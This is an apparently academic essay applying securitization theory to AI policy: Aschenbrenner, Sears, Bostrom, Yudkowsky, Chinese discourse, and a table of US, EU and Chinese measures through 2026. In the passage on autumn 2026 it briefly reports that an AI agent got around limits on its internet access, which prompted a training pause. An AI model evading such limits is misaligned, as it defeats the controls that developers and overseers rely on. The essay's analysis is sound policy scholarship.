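The critic also argued that the prospect of such a weapon could lead to war. A country that expects a rival to neutralize its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". The critic concluded that both sides should prefer an agreement. He thought they were better placed to reach one than the negotiators of 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side can be sure of winning.

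Such a treaty would still need a way to catch cheats. Aschenbrenner expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide, but a stolen model or a better training method would be easy to hide. Both writers are therefore partly right about verification, and how well it would work depends on how much AI progress comes from huge data centres.

### The replies to the critic

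Several readers accepted the criticism of Aschenbrenner but doubted the alternative, in which governments agree to protect humanity together. He dismisses calls for an indefinite pause with little argument ("they are clearly not the way"), so he has not shown that a national project is the only option. But it does not follow that governments would cooperate. One reader found no explanation of why such cooperation should be feasible for AI, and pointed out that in Sears's cases of agreement, such as the protection of the ozone layer, states gave up far less than they would by forgoing superintelligence.

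In the summer of 2024, Donald Trump looked likely to return to the presidency with JD Vance, who seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. In another reply, a reader argued that national security officials might be the only people who could persuade a Republican government to act. In securitization theory's terms, the officials were the audience whose consent would make action possible, and they respond more readily to warnings about China than to warnings about threats to humanity.

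The critic answered that the failure of one plan does not make another safe, and that national security thinking has a poor record on such dangers. He also mentioned measures that need no securitization, including technical standards, tests and legal duties for developers. His reply is a good answer to anyone who wants a crash project, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to brief security officials, because an official who learns how a model could help a terrorist may ask for better safeguards rather than a faster model.

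This dispute rests on a disagreement about how hard AI is to control, which neither the word counts nor Sears's history can settle. Aschenbrenner calls the dangers "manageable" and thinks that a few extra months at the right moment could make the difference. If he is right, a lead of a year or two is extremely valuable. But if learning to control AI takes decades, no country can get far enough ahead, and hurrying towards superintelligence only leaves less time to learn.

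The former Pentagon official tries to keep both narratives. He describes one race between the United States and China and another of "humanity against time", and warns that confusing them "invites catastrophe". He advises dominating the first without causing disaster in the second. But both races involve the same companies, chips and models, so hurrying in one usually means hurrying in the other.

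### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government can protect all of humanity while thinking only of its own country. For example, a government worried that terrorists could use AI to design a disease might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Its motive would be national, but preventing the disease would also protect people in other countries to which it could have spread.

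Governments also want to remain the strongest armed force on their own territory. Criminals with powerful AI, or AI systems that no one controls, would threaten that position in Beijing as much as in Washington. Rivals could therefore share this fear without caring about each other's citizens, and each could start with domestic measures that are easier to arrange than a treaty.

Even a measure aimed at a rival can have wider benefits. If the United States makes its companies protect model weights to stop China from copying them, it also keeps terrorists from getting the models and may slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government describes the threat and what it does about it.

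Their historical example only partly supports their argument. They write that states first gave up biological weapons for national reasons and then negotiated the 1972 convention, and that the American decision lowered the global risk of biological attack. The United States did act first, but the Soviet Union broke the convention, so American restraint reduced the danger from American weapons and did little about Soviet ones.

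National safeguards on AI have a similar limit. If nine countries restrict what their models can do in biology and a tenth lets anyone download an unrestricted one, an attacker will use the tenth country's model. National safeguards may still delay misuse and give other countries an example to follow, but they protect everyone only if most countries with capable models adopt them.

The argument fails when a measure makes one country safer by making it stronger than others, without making the technology less dangerous. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect that states will militarize AI, spend more on racing and take less care if they see it mainly as a contest. At the extreme, a state that feared falling permanently behind might attack a rival's data centres. Protecting a dangerous model's weights keeps it out of the wrong hands, but may also make a government confident enough to build the next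 model faster, since it no longer fears that a rival will steal the result.

### Proposals in Washington and London

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks. The commission asked for long-term government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and the highest military priority for their supplies.

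Aschenbrenner wanted a state project partly so that it could stop and check its work. The commission's recommendation called for a race but included no such checks. The recommendation was a securitizing move addressed to Congress, its legal audience. Congress is free to ignore the advice, so its publication does not show that Congress agreed.

*America's Superintelligence Project* followed in 2025 and concentrated on spies and saboteurs. According to the report, the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because evidence of successful espionage is usually secret or missing. But the report also warns that a state project would be difficult to set up and protect.

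In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued on grounds of national survival against an American Manhattan Project for AI. They said it would provoke China and be too large to hide. Schmidt had run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

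*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence as the alternative. A country that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens its rivals with disaster, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the system. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each country knows this, so none makes the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already exists. It also recommends controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment to keep the United States competitive, for instance in making chips.

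The strategy is a counterexample to the idea that national securitization always leads to a race, because each nation's fear for itself is supposed to produce restraint. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Under the AI version, a government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence that a rival's training run had become too dangerous, and strike before any harm occurred. If it misjudged, it could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Countries might also hide or scatter their data centres, which would make the next judgement harder. Clear limits and inspections would reduce these dangers, and a treaty would need much the same tools.

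In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. Days earlier in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had told governments that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, so the new name also suited the US government.

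The renaming is weak evidence that Britain securitized AI. The institute continued to test models, mostly with the companies' cooperation, and gained no emergency powers. Later in 2025 it started a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which would have fitted the old name equally well. The new name did narrow the institute's public purpose, since concerns such as bias, which a safety body might have studied, no longer had an obvious place there.

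### How China's government presents AI

The change of name from "safety" to "security" would hardly show in Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a system that works reliably, one that foreigners cannot sabotage, or one that produces no content the Party objects to.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, used securitization theory to study official Chinese statements about AI. He found that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The government drew on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the Party's concern with staying in power, and rivalry with other great powers made these appeals more persuasive.

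This is an unusual use of securitization, because in the 1998 model an actor wants permission to break the rules. China's leaders rarely need permission from a city government or an AI company, but they do need its money and effort. Zeng's study therefore shows that an audience can matter even when it cannot refuse. Like other studies of official discourse, it is limited to what leaders want people to hear. They may talk about danger abroad because it helps persuade provincial officials to fund laboratories.

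Zeng warned that security talk could make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalist and seriously damage the industry. So far the industry has done better than this warning suggested. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the release shook financial markets around the world.

The study also came before ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng describes how the American chatbot's success made Chinese officials worry about losing the technological competition and about foreign ideas undermining the regime. China responded partly with rules on generative AI meant to keep the country stable. Zeng places this in a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to make itself safer look threatening to the other. The rules also show that a government can fear a rival's AI and still restrict its own companies.

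Chinese officials have since begun to discuss other dangers. In January 2025 one of the country's seven most senior leaders warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports. The following month, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment sees the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty.

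Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern about the misuse of freely available models and the loss of control over AI in a safety framework that China issued in September 2025. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted by China Daily, wrote in a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Under Sears's scheme, the nation and humanity would compete for priority, but Wang lists both among the things the framework protects.

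The speech in Davos may have been tactical, since a country that is behind in a race gains from persuading the leader to slow down. Chinese safety rules also protect the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that standards issued in the name of AI safety that March follow the Party's existing system of information control. An American and a Chinese diplomat could agree that AI must be safe even if the American was thinking of engineered diseases and the Chinese diplomat of political dissent.

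Concern about the most extreme risks has also had limited effect on Chinese law. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that a revised Cybersecurity Law included a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that new guidelines for AI emergencies mention extreme risks only briefly. The newsletter also found that experts were still the main people raising these risks at the World Internet Conference in late 2025, and that the official summaries of the opening sessions barely mentioned AI. Xi Jinping himself has since spoken at the World AI Conference about losing control of AI.

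## Which exceptional measures have followed

The theory predicts that if a securitizing move succeeds, its audience will tolerate measures it would normally refuse. Scientists have warned since at least 2014 that AI could endanger humanity, and officials in several countries have called it a matter of national security for nearly as long. If either claim had fully persuaded its audience, governments would probably have broken some of their own rules by now.

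### A test for exceptional measures

In securitization theory, a measure is exceptional if the people responsible said that the survival of something depended on it, and if they either suspended a rule that normally binds them, such as the need for a court order, or avoided the debate or scrutiny the measure would usually face. A law can be strict, expensive and frightening without meeting this definition.

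In October 2001, for example, President Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international calls without the warrants that a 1978 law required. He told only a few members of Congress, and his lawyers later defended the programme as protection for a nation under attack. The answer to all three questions is yes for this programme and no for a speed limit, even one that saves many lives.

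Emergency powers that a legislature has granted in advance are harder to classify as exceptional. A president who uses them can act drastically without breaking the law, but the action needs no new vote and gets less scrutiny than usual.

The test covers only what governments have done, not what their audiences would tolerate. Even if governments have taken no exceptional measures, their audiences might still accept one after a disaster.

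### Bostrom's surveillance scenario

The most drastic measures have only been proposed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He argued that the only general protection would be far stronger policing and global governance than exist today.

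In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion people, that means more than 8,000 attackers. Censorship would fail because others could rediscover the method, and no government can remove glass and batteries from the economy. The police would have to catch people while they were still preparing.

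Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software classifies the wearer's movements and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for a better view or send a drone. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. Governments without such a system might jail anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting an attack. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

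Bostrom argues that black balls give governments some reason to build such powers, but he leaves open whether the reasons against are stronger. He names several of those: despots could use the system to crush rebellions, people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and a bad world government might never lose power. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories. In the scenario, AI carries out the surveillance, and he mentions AI only briefly as a possible source of a black ball.

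In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) call Bostrom's essay the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. (Corry is the political scientist who distinguished threats from risks.) "Uncritical" is unfair to Bostrom, who lists many objections. Their stronger criticism is their observation that he wants protection against the mere possibility of a threat.

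A surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours before an attack. Bostrom therefore considers building it before any black ball appears and keeping it on standby. In the Copenhagen model, people hear about a threat and then decide which measures to allow, but here they would have to consent before any threat was visible. Withdrawing consent later would also be hard, since supporters could present the absence of attacks as proof that the system worked.

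### Yudkowsky's moratorium

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, proposed using force to stop AI. In March 2023 he declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. In his *Time* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he explained that he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

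He argued that AI systems were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of what went on inside them, and that nobody had a plan for controlling a system smarter than its makers. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he expected the first failure here to kill everyone. He thought a solution could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would achieve little.

Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every graphics processor sold, since developers use them to train AI. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He wanted diplomats to avoid presenting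 the plan as a conflict between nations, because everyone would live or die together. His proposal is a very clear case of what Sears called humanity securitization.

LessWrong readers of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about whether he had called for violence. Some compared his plan for an international agreement to arms-control treaties, which they thought make war less likely when everyone knows how the parties will enforce them. Others pointed out that he had written about countries outside the agreement. One compared the plan to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters also justified as pre-emptive self-defence. Yudkowsky later said he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first, and he accepted that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them.

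Whether Yudkowsky's plan counts as an exceptional measure depends partly on whether the Security Council authorizes the use of force. The UN Charter forbids states to attack each other except in self-defence or with the Council's authorization. A coalition that bombed a non-member's data centre on its own authority would break that rule in the name of human survival, but the same strike would be lawful with the Council's approval. The ban on training could be an ordinary treaty, and Yudkowsky did not try to avoid debate, since he published the plan in a mass-market magazine.

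Data centres have since come under attack for other reasons. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres* (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and presents cloud computing as a new military target. The strikes would be poor evidence that anyone had securitized AI, which is why the test includes the stated reason as well as the act.

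### The record since 2022

No government has adopted anything like either proposal. The table applies the test to the main measures that governments and companies have taken.

| Measure | Rule suspended? | Scrutiny bypassed? | Survival the stated reason? | Referent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, from 2022 | No | Partly: most took effect before public comment | No: national security | The United States and its allies |
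| Biden's executive order, 2023 | No | Partly: it used older emergency laws | No: safety, rights and national security | The American public and nation |
| Revocation of Biden's order, 2025 | No | No | No: innovation | American leadership in AI |
| US energy emergency, 2025 | Yes: it shortened environmental reviews | Partly | No: energy supply, the economy and national security | The American economy and nation |
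| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | No | No: health, safety and rights | People in the EU |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | No | No | No: prevention of catastrophes | The public |
| Companies' training pauses, 2026 | No | No | No: weak safeguards | None clearly named |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Partly: no vote, but no legal force | No: self-policing | None clearly named |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | No | No | No: communication about incidents | None clearly named |
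| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | No | No: staying ahead | American leadership and the public |
| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | No | No | No: preventing misuse | American leadership in AI |

### Chips, reports and power stations

The chip controls come closest to a traditional security measure. American agencies normally publish a draft regulation and take comments before it takes effect, but in 2018 Congress exempted export controls from this process. The Commerce Department announced the controls on October 7, 2022, and brought most of them into force within two weeks. The controls also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, which led some engineers to leave their jobs.

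Officials justified the controls by pointing to China's military, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own people. They said national security was at stake, but not that the United States would cease to exist. In a 2019 dissertation that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, Jade Leung had predicted that states would increasingly restrict AI developers on national security grounds, with export controls as a likely instrument.

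Officials did not have to persuade the public that survival was at stake to justify the 2022 export controls, because Congress had long treated certain exports as a security matter. According to the Copenhagen School's 1998 book, urgency about a persistent threat can become part of an institution's routine, and officials then no longer need to make the case each time. On that reading, the controls extended an existing securitization of military technology in rivals' hands to a new product.

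In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker AI chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. Several lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If they were right, the government broke a rule to relax a security measure. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but few governments would allow such sales if they believed their country's survival depended on preventing them.

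Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No model known at the time had been trained with that many. A section on foreigners who train large models through American cloud companies relied on a national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

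Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for military production, not for regulating software. Their complaint about the lack of legislative scrutiny is serious, because Congress had never voted on these duties for AI companies. But the duties were mild, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare them with standard practice for drugs and aircraft.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. His administration complained that such rules held back American companies, but he did not claim that the danger had passed. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order.

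The same day, Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the order, he referred to the country's place at the forefront of technology. The next day, while announcing Stargate, a huge data-centre project, he said he would use emergency declarations to help build it. In April the Interior Department cut some environmental reviews of energy projects from about a year to two weeks. Trump also told the Energy Department to use its emergency powers to keep power stations running, partly because of demand from AI data centres. In May, about a week before a coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open.

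The energy emergency is the clearest case in the table of a government setting ordinary rules aside. The government did this partly to get more AI. Trump described the threat as a shortage of power.

### Laws that mention catastrophe

The European Union and several American states have passed laws meant to prevent the kinds of disaster that scientists warn about. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. In the three years between, companies lobbied, governments bargained and members of parliament proposed hundreds of amendments.

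The AI Act's security exceptions loosen its restrictions on AI. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for defence or national security. For exceptional reasons of public security, authorities can also let a high-risk system into use before it has passed the normal checks. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's duties, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered them necessary for survival.

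California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature drew on their report to write this lighter bill. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, a scale that a plane crash can reach. However, it exempts incident reports from California's public-records act, so citizens will see less of them than officials do.

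Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, but it takes effect only in January 2027. A government would be unlikely to wait a year if it saw an immediate threat to survival.

The legislators who voted for these laws held hearings, compromised with opponents and accepted that a governor could veto the result, even though some of them may well have feared human extinction.

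### The autumn of 2026

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September it announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, because an agent had got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions were expensive, but they were not exceptional measures in the theory's sense, because a company can stop its own work without suspending any political rule. They would have qualified if a government had ordered them without a legal basis.

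The companies then promised the White House that they would police themselves. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", while arguing that slowing down could give Chinese firms an advantage and that existing law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI. The accord bypassed Congress but gave the government no new power over anyone. In May, X-Risk Daily had claimed in a headline that the White House was moving towards licensing AI models much as regulators license drugs, but the accord fell far short of that.

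On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services, but so far it is a committee, and none of its planned work avoids debate. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also review how the government learns about breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to respond under existing legal powers. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

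The Force's purpose is to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, and he argued that being first would help the country deal with the other dangers. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024, but he wanted the government to take over the project, while Clayton's committee leaves it with the companies.

The Justice Department announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memorandum directs it to coordinate investigations, recommend priorities for prosecutors and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its targets are foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. Prosecutors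 will still have to prove their cases in court. The task force also absorbs a team set up in January to challenge state AI laws, so it may sometimes argue in court for weaker safeguards.

The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026) traces the name to an executive order of September 29, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order reportedly gives the new term the legal definition Congress had already given the old one, so the change in vocabulary gave nobody any new powers.

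On September 25, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Cybernews reports that four days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. Even a successful dialogue would be ordinary diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because they feared nuclear war, but they did it through a normal agreement.

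### Security through routine

A search for declared emergencies may miss the routine security work that the Paris School studies. On that school's view, it matters that an intelligence chief now leads AI policy in the White House and that the FBI and the National Security Division have seats on the Justice Department's task force. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the Department of Homeland Security had already involved its office for countering weapons of mass destruction and its cybersecurity agency.

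Companies have also taken measures. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers read conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others, and may refer serious cases to the police. A month later, Anthropic stopped selling its services to mostly Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. The two companies could make these changes to how they handle customers without a vote or a speech about survival.

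Hobson and Corry help explain why such measures might spread. A risk can be distant and uncertain, so there is nearly always something more to guard against. They warn of a "politics of unease" in which security measures multiply even though nobody wanted so many. For example, a programme that checks whether users ask suspicious questions can run for as long as the product exists.

The evidence that monitoring has securitized AI is weak, though the concern is reasonable. Banks have checked their customers for money laundering for decades, and few people would say that governments have securitized banking. Routine measures can also disappear, as Biden's reporting rules did. The evidence would be stronger if information that companies collected for safety regularly went to intelligence agencies, or if police began to use it for unrelated purposes such as deporting migrants. Researchers would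 need company records and agency budgets to find out.

### How far AI has been securitized

Scientists and company heads have made many securitizing moves on humanity's behalf, but no government has responded with an exceptional measure. The laws closest to their concerns went through the ordinary legislative process, and most are milder than what the scientists asked for.

Securitization on the nation's behalf has gone further, above all in the United States. The US government already had institutions that could restrict trade with a rival without much public debate, and it used them to restrict trade in AI chips. The White House and the security agencies now say the country must defend its lead in AI. But they usually promise that the United States will be first, and seldom say that its survival depends on it. By the strict test, this is still a securitizing move with limited results.

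The test works less well for China. Its leaders can restrict companies and keep policies secret without suspending any rule, so the lack of a visible exception there shows very little.

Washington also frames AI differently from the scientists, whose warnings present it as the threat. The Justice Department's memorandum, as National Law Review quotes it, calls for America's leadership in AI to be "safeguarded against compromise", which puts the technology close to the referent object and makes thieves, fraudsters and foreign states the threat. An official who sees AI this way has good reason to guard data centres but little reason to limit what companies build in them.

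This conclusion would change if a government seized a data centre without a court order and said that human survival required it. It would also change if a government secretly limited research for the same reason, or attacked a foreign laboratory to stop a dangerous training run. A licensing law passed after open debate would not count as an exceptional measure.

Two developments could soon provide evidence. If its 120 days began with the October announcement, the Super Intelligence Force should report around the start of February 2027, and it could ask for powers the government does not yet have. A new Congress also takes office in January. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House, and expects them to investigate the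 AI companies' dealings with the administration. Such investigations would increase scrutiny, whereas securitization theory predicts less of it.

A disaster could quickly change which measures governments adopt. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after September 11, 2001. It could move that fast partly because officials had wanted many of the powers for years and had proposals ready.

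## Should human survival be treated as a security matter?

*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposes that governments adopt a separate security policy for the survival of humanity, which Sears calls existential security. The policy would address "anthropogenic existential threats", meaning dangers that people create and that could bring down civilization or, at worst, kill everyone. These include nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and possibly advanced AI, but not natural dangers such as asteroids.

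Sears thought that security, whatever it protects, means using policy to keep something that might not survive from being lost, so humankind can replace the nation as the referent object. In a later article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he called humanity's ability to destroy itself a "revolution" in the material conditions of politics. A strong state could once expect to outlive a weak neighbour, but its strength might not help it survive a nuclear winter.

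Sears found serious limitations in two other ideas of security that were already in use. National security protects the state, usually from other states, and he warned that it could make existential threats worse. A government that fears a rival's engineered viruses, for example, may set up a laboratory to make its own. Human security, which the United Nations Development Programme popularized in 1994, protects individuals from hunger, disease, violence and repression. It is useful to people whose governments neglect or attack them, but it draws attention to harms that people already suffer, so a technology that has hurt nobody yet would rank low even if it might one day kill everyone.

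According to an online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Sears's article, the means of existential security include mutual restraint and resilience, and policymakers should look several generations ahead. For AI, restraint could mean that countries agree not to train certain systems, and resilience could mean hospitals and power grids that keep working when software fails. The main actors in the abstract are states and global institutions, so the framework relies on governments whose habits Sears wanted to change.

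### The nuclear precedent

Lewis-Jones uses Sears's framework to ask why governments have not put humanity's survival first in eighty years of nuclear policy. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", yet every nuclear power still relies on deterrence, which works only if other states believe it might fight such a war. Researchers in Washington and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recently played out a war over Taiwan 15 times, and Lewis-Jones reports that three of the games ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

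His explanation is that states want to preserve a stable identity as well as their physical existence, and that they will risk their existence to keep that identity. Scholars call this stable identity ontological security. Jennifer Mitzen, one of the theorists he draws on, argues that a country can become attached to a dangerous rivalry because it defines itself through that rivalry. NATO, for instance, says it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. A member that wanted to disarm would have to give up its weapons and also change its idea of what kind of country it is.

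The identity explanation is hard to test. Every state that keeps its nuclear weapons seems to confirm it, but fear could also lead a state to keep them, since a country that disarms alone is exposed to those that do not. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and apartheid was collapsing. Both its enemies and its identity were changing, so the case fits either explanation.

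Lewis-Jones is more persuasive about a second obstacle. He concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. This is awkward because Sears designed existential security as an alternative to national security, and a government that joins out of self-interest can leave for the same reason.

Supporters also disagree about what institutions the idea requires. Campbell Craig wants a world state that controls all weapons of war. Daniel Deudney thinks governments are far more likely to accept verified cuts in their arsenals than to give a central body decisive military power. Lewis-Jones prefers "common security", in which adversaries seek safety with each other instead of against each other. That idea comes from a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme.

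AI may be an easier case than nuclear weapons because no army has yet built its plans around superintelligence. But American officials already speak of leading in AI as part of what makes the country great. If Lewis-Jones is right, better evidence of danger will not be enough to change their minds.

### Objections to securing humanity

Hobson and Corry credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security into a field that had mostly taken the word for granted. But they regard existential security as itself a securitizing move, and they distrust its referent object, "humanity," because it makes eight billion people look like one party with one interest. In the past, those who spoke for humanity or civilization also decided who belonged to it, and they classed some peoples as savages who were part of nature. People also differ in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how exposed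 they are to them. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would define humanity's interest and choose the means of protecting it, and that the existing hierarchy of states would continue in the name of humanity.

Defenders of treating human survival as a security matter can reply that extinction would kill everyone, so everyone shares at least an interest in avoiding it. Speaking for humanity also doesn't require everyone to carry an equal burden. The countries that signed the 1992 climate convention called climate change a common concern of humankind and still agreed that rich countries should do more about it.

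Refusing to treat survival as a security matter also harms people if the danger is real. A farmer in Malawi has no say in what laboratories in California or Hangzhou train, and she would die with everyone else if one of them made a fatal mistake. Without public control, a small elite of company executives still makes the decisions. Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore stronger against particular remedies than against the idea of protecting humanity. If a ban on some kinds of AI delayed a diagnostic tool for a country with few doctors, that country should have helped write the ban and get something in return.

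They also object that Sears replaces threats with risks, which leaves security measures without a natural limit. Counting future generations makes the problem much worse. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live if humanity never left Earth. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If future people count equally, it saves ten billion, more than everyone now alive. By that reasoning, governments could justify almost any sacrifice to reduce a small risk, and then another sacrifice for the next one.

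Supporters of existential security can keep the policy without this arithmetic. They can count only living people, ignore dangers below some minimum probability, and make every measure expire unless a legislature renews it. Presenting AI as a risk may also lead to inspections and safety margins rather than an emergency, as Corry's own work on riskification suggests. These limits are sensible, but a court or parliament would need to enforce them, since a security agency can nearly always find a reason to continue.

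The last objection concerns the language of security. Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same when its object changes, because a particular history shaped that logic. From about 1940, above all in the United States, institutions of "national security" replaced ministries of war and brought habits of secrecy, sovereignty and dividing the world into friends and enemies. Wæver built his theory on how people used the word "security" in that period. Applying the same vocabulary to the planet may unintentionally bring in the idea of a planetary sovereign, or may help a powerful state pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

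One can answer that states control the armies, courts and customs offices, so any serious AI policy will use their tools, whatever people call it. The vocabulary of security has also changed before, with the terms "human security" and "common security". But recent events support this objection better than the other two. After years of warnings on humanity's behalf, the White House created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead. However, Hobson and Corry do not offer another framework, and a government that stopped using the word "security" might keep the same habits.

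### Who chooses the risks

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote their paper, make a similar criticism of their own field. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. Followers of this approach believe that technology could create beings with far better lives than ours, that people ought to maximize total well-being, and that the distant future matters most. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war, but also if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

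Cremer and Kemp also point out that the field is concentrated in a few elite universities and depends heavily on very rich donors. In the 2024 version of the paper, they add that the field's approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risk. None of this shows that the field's warnings are false, but it does matter when such a small group recommends surveillance or pre-emptive attacks that would affect everyone.

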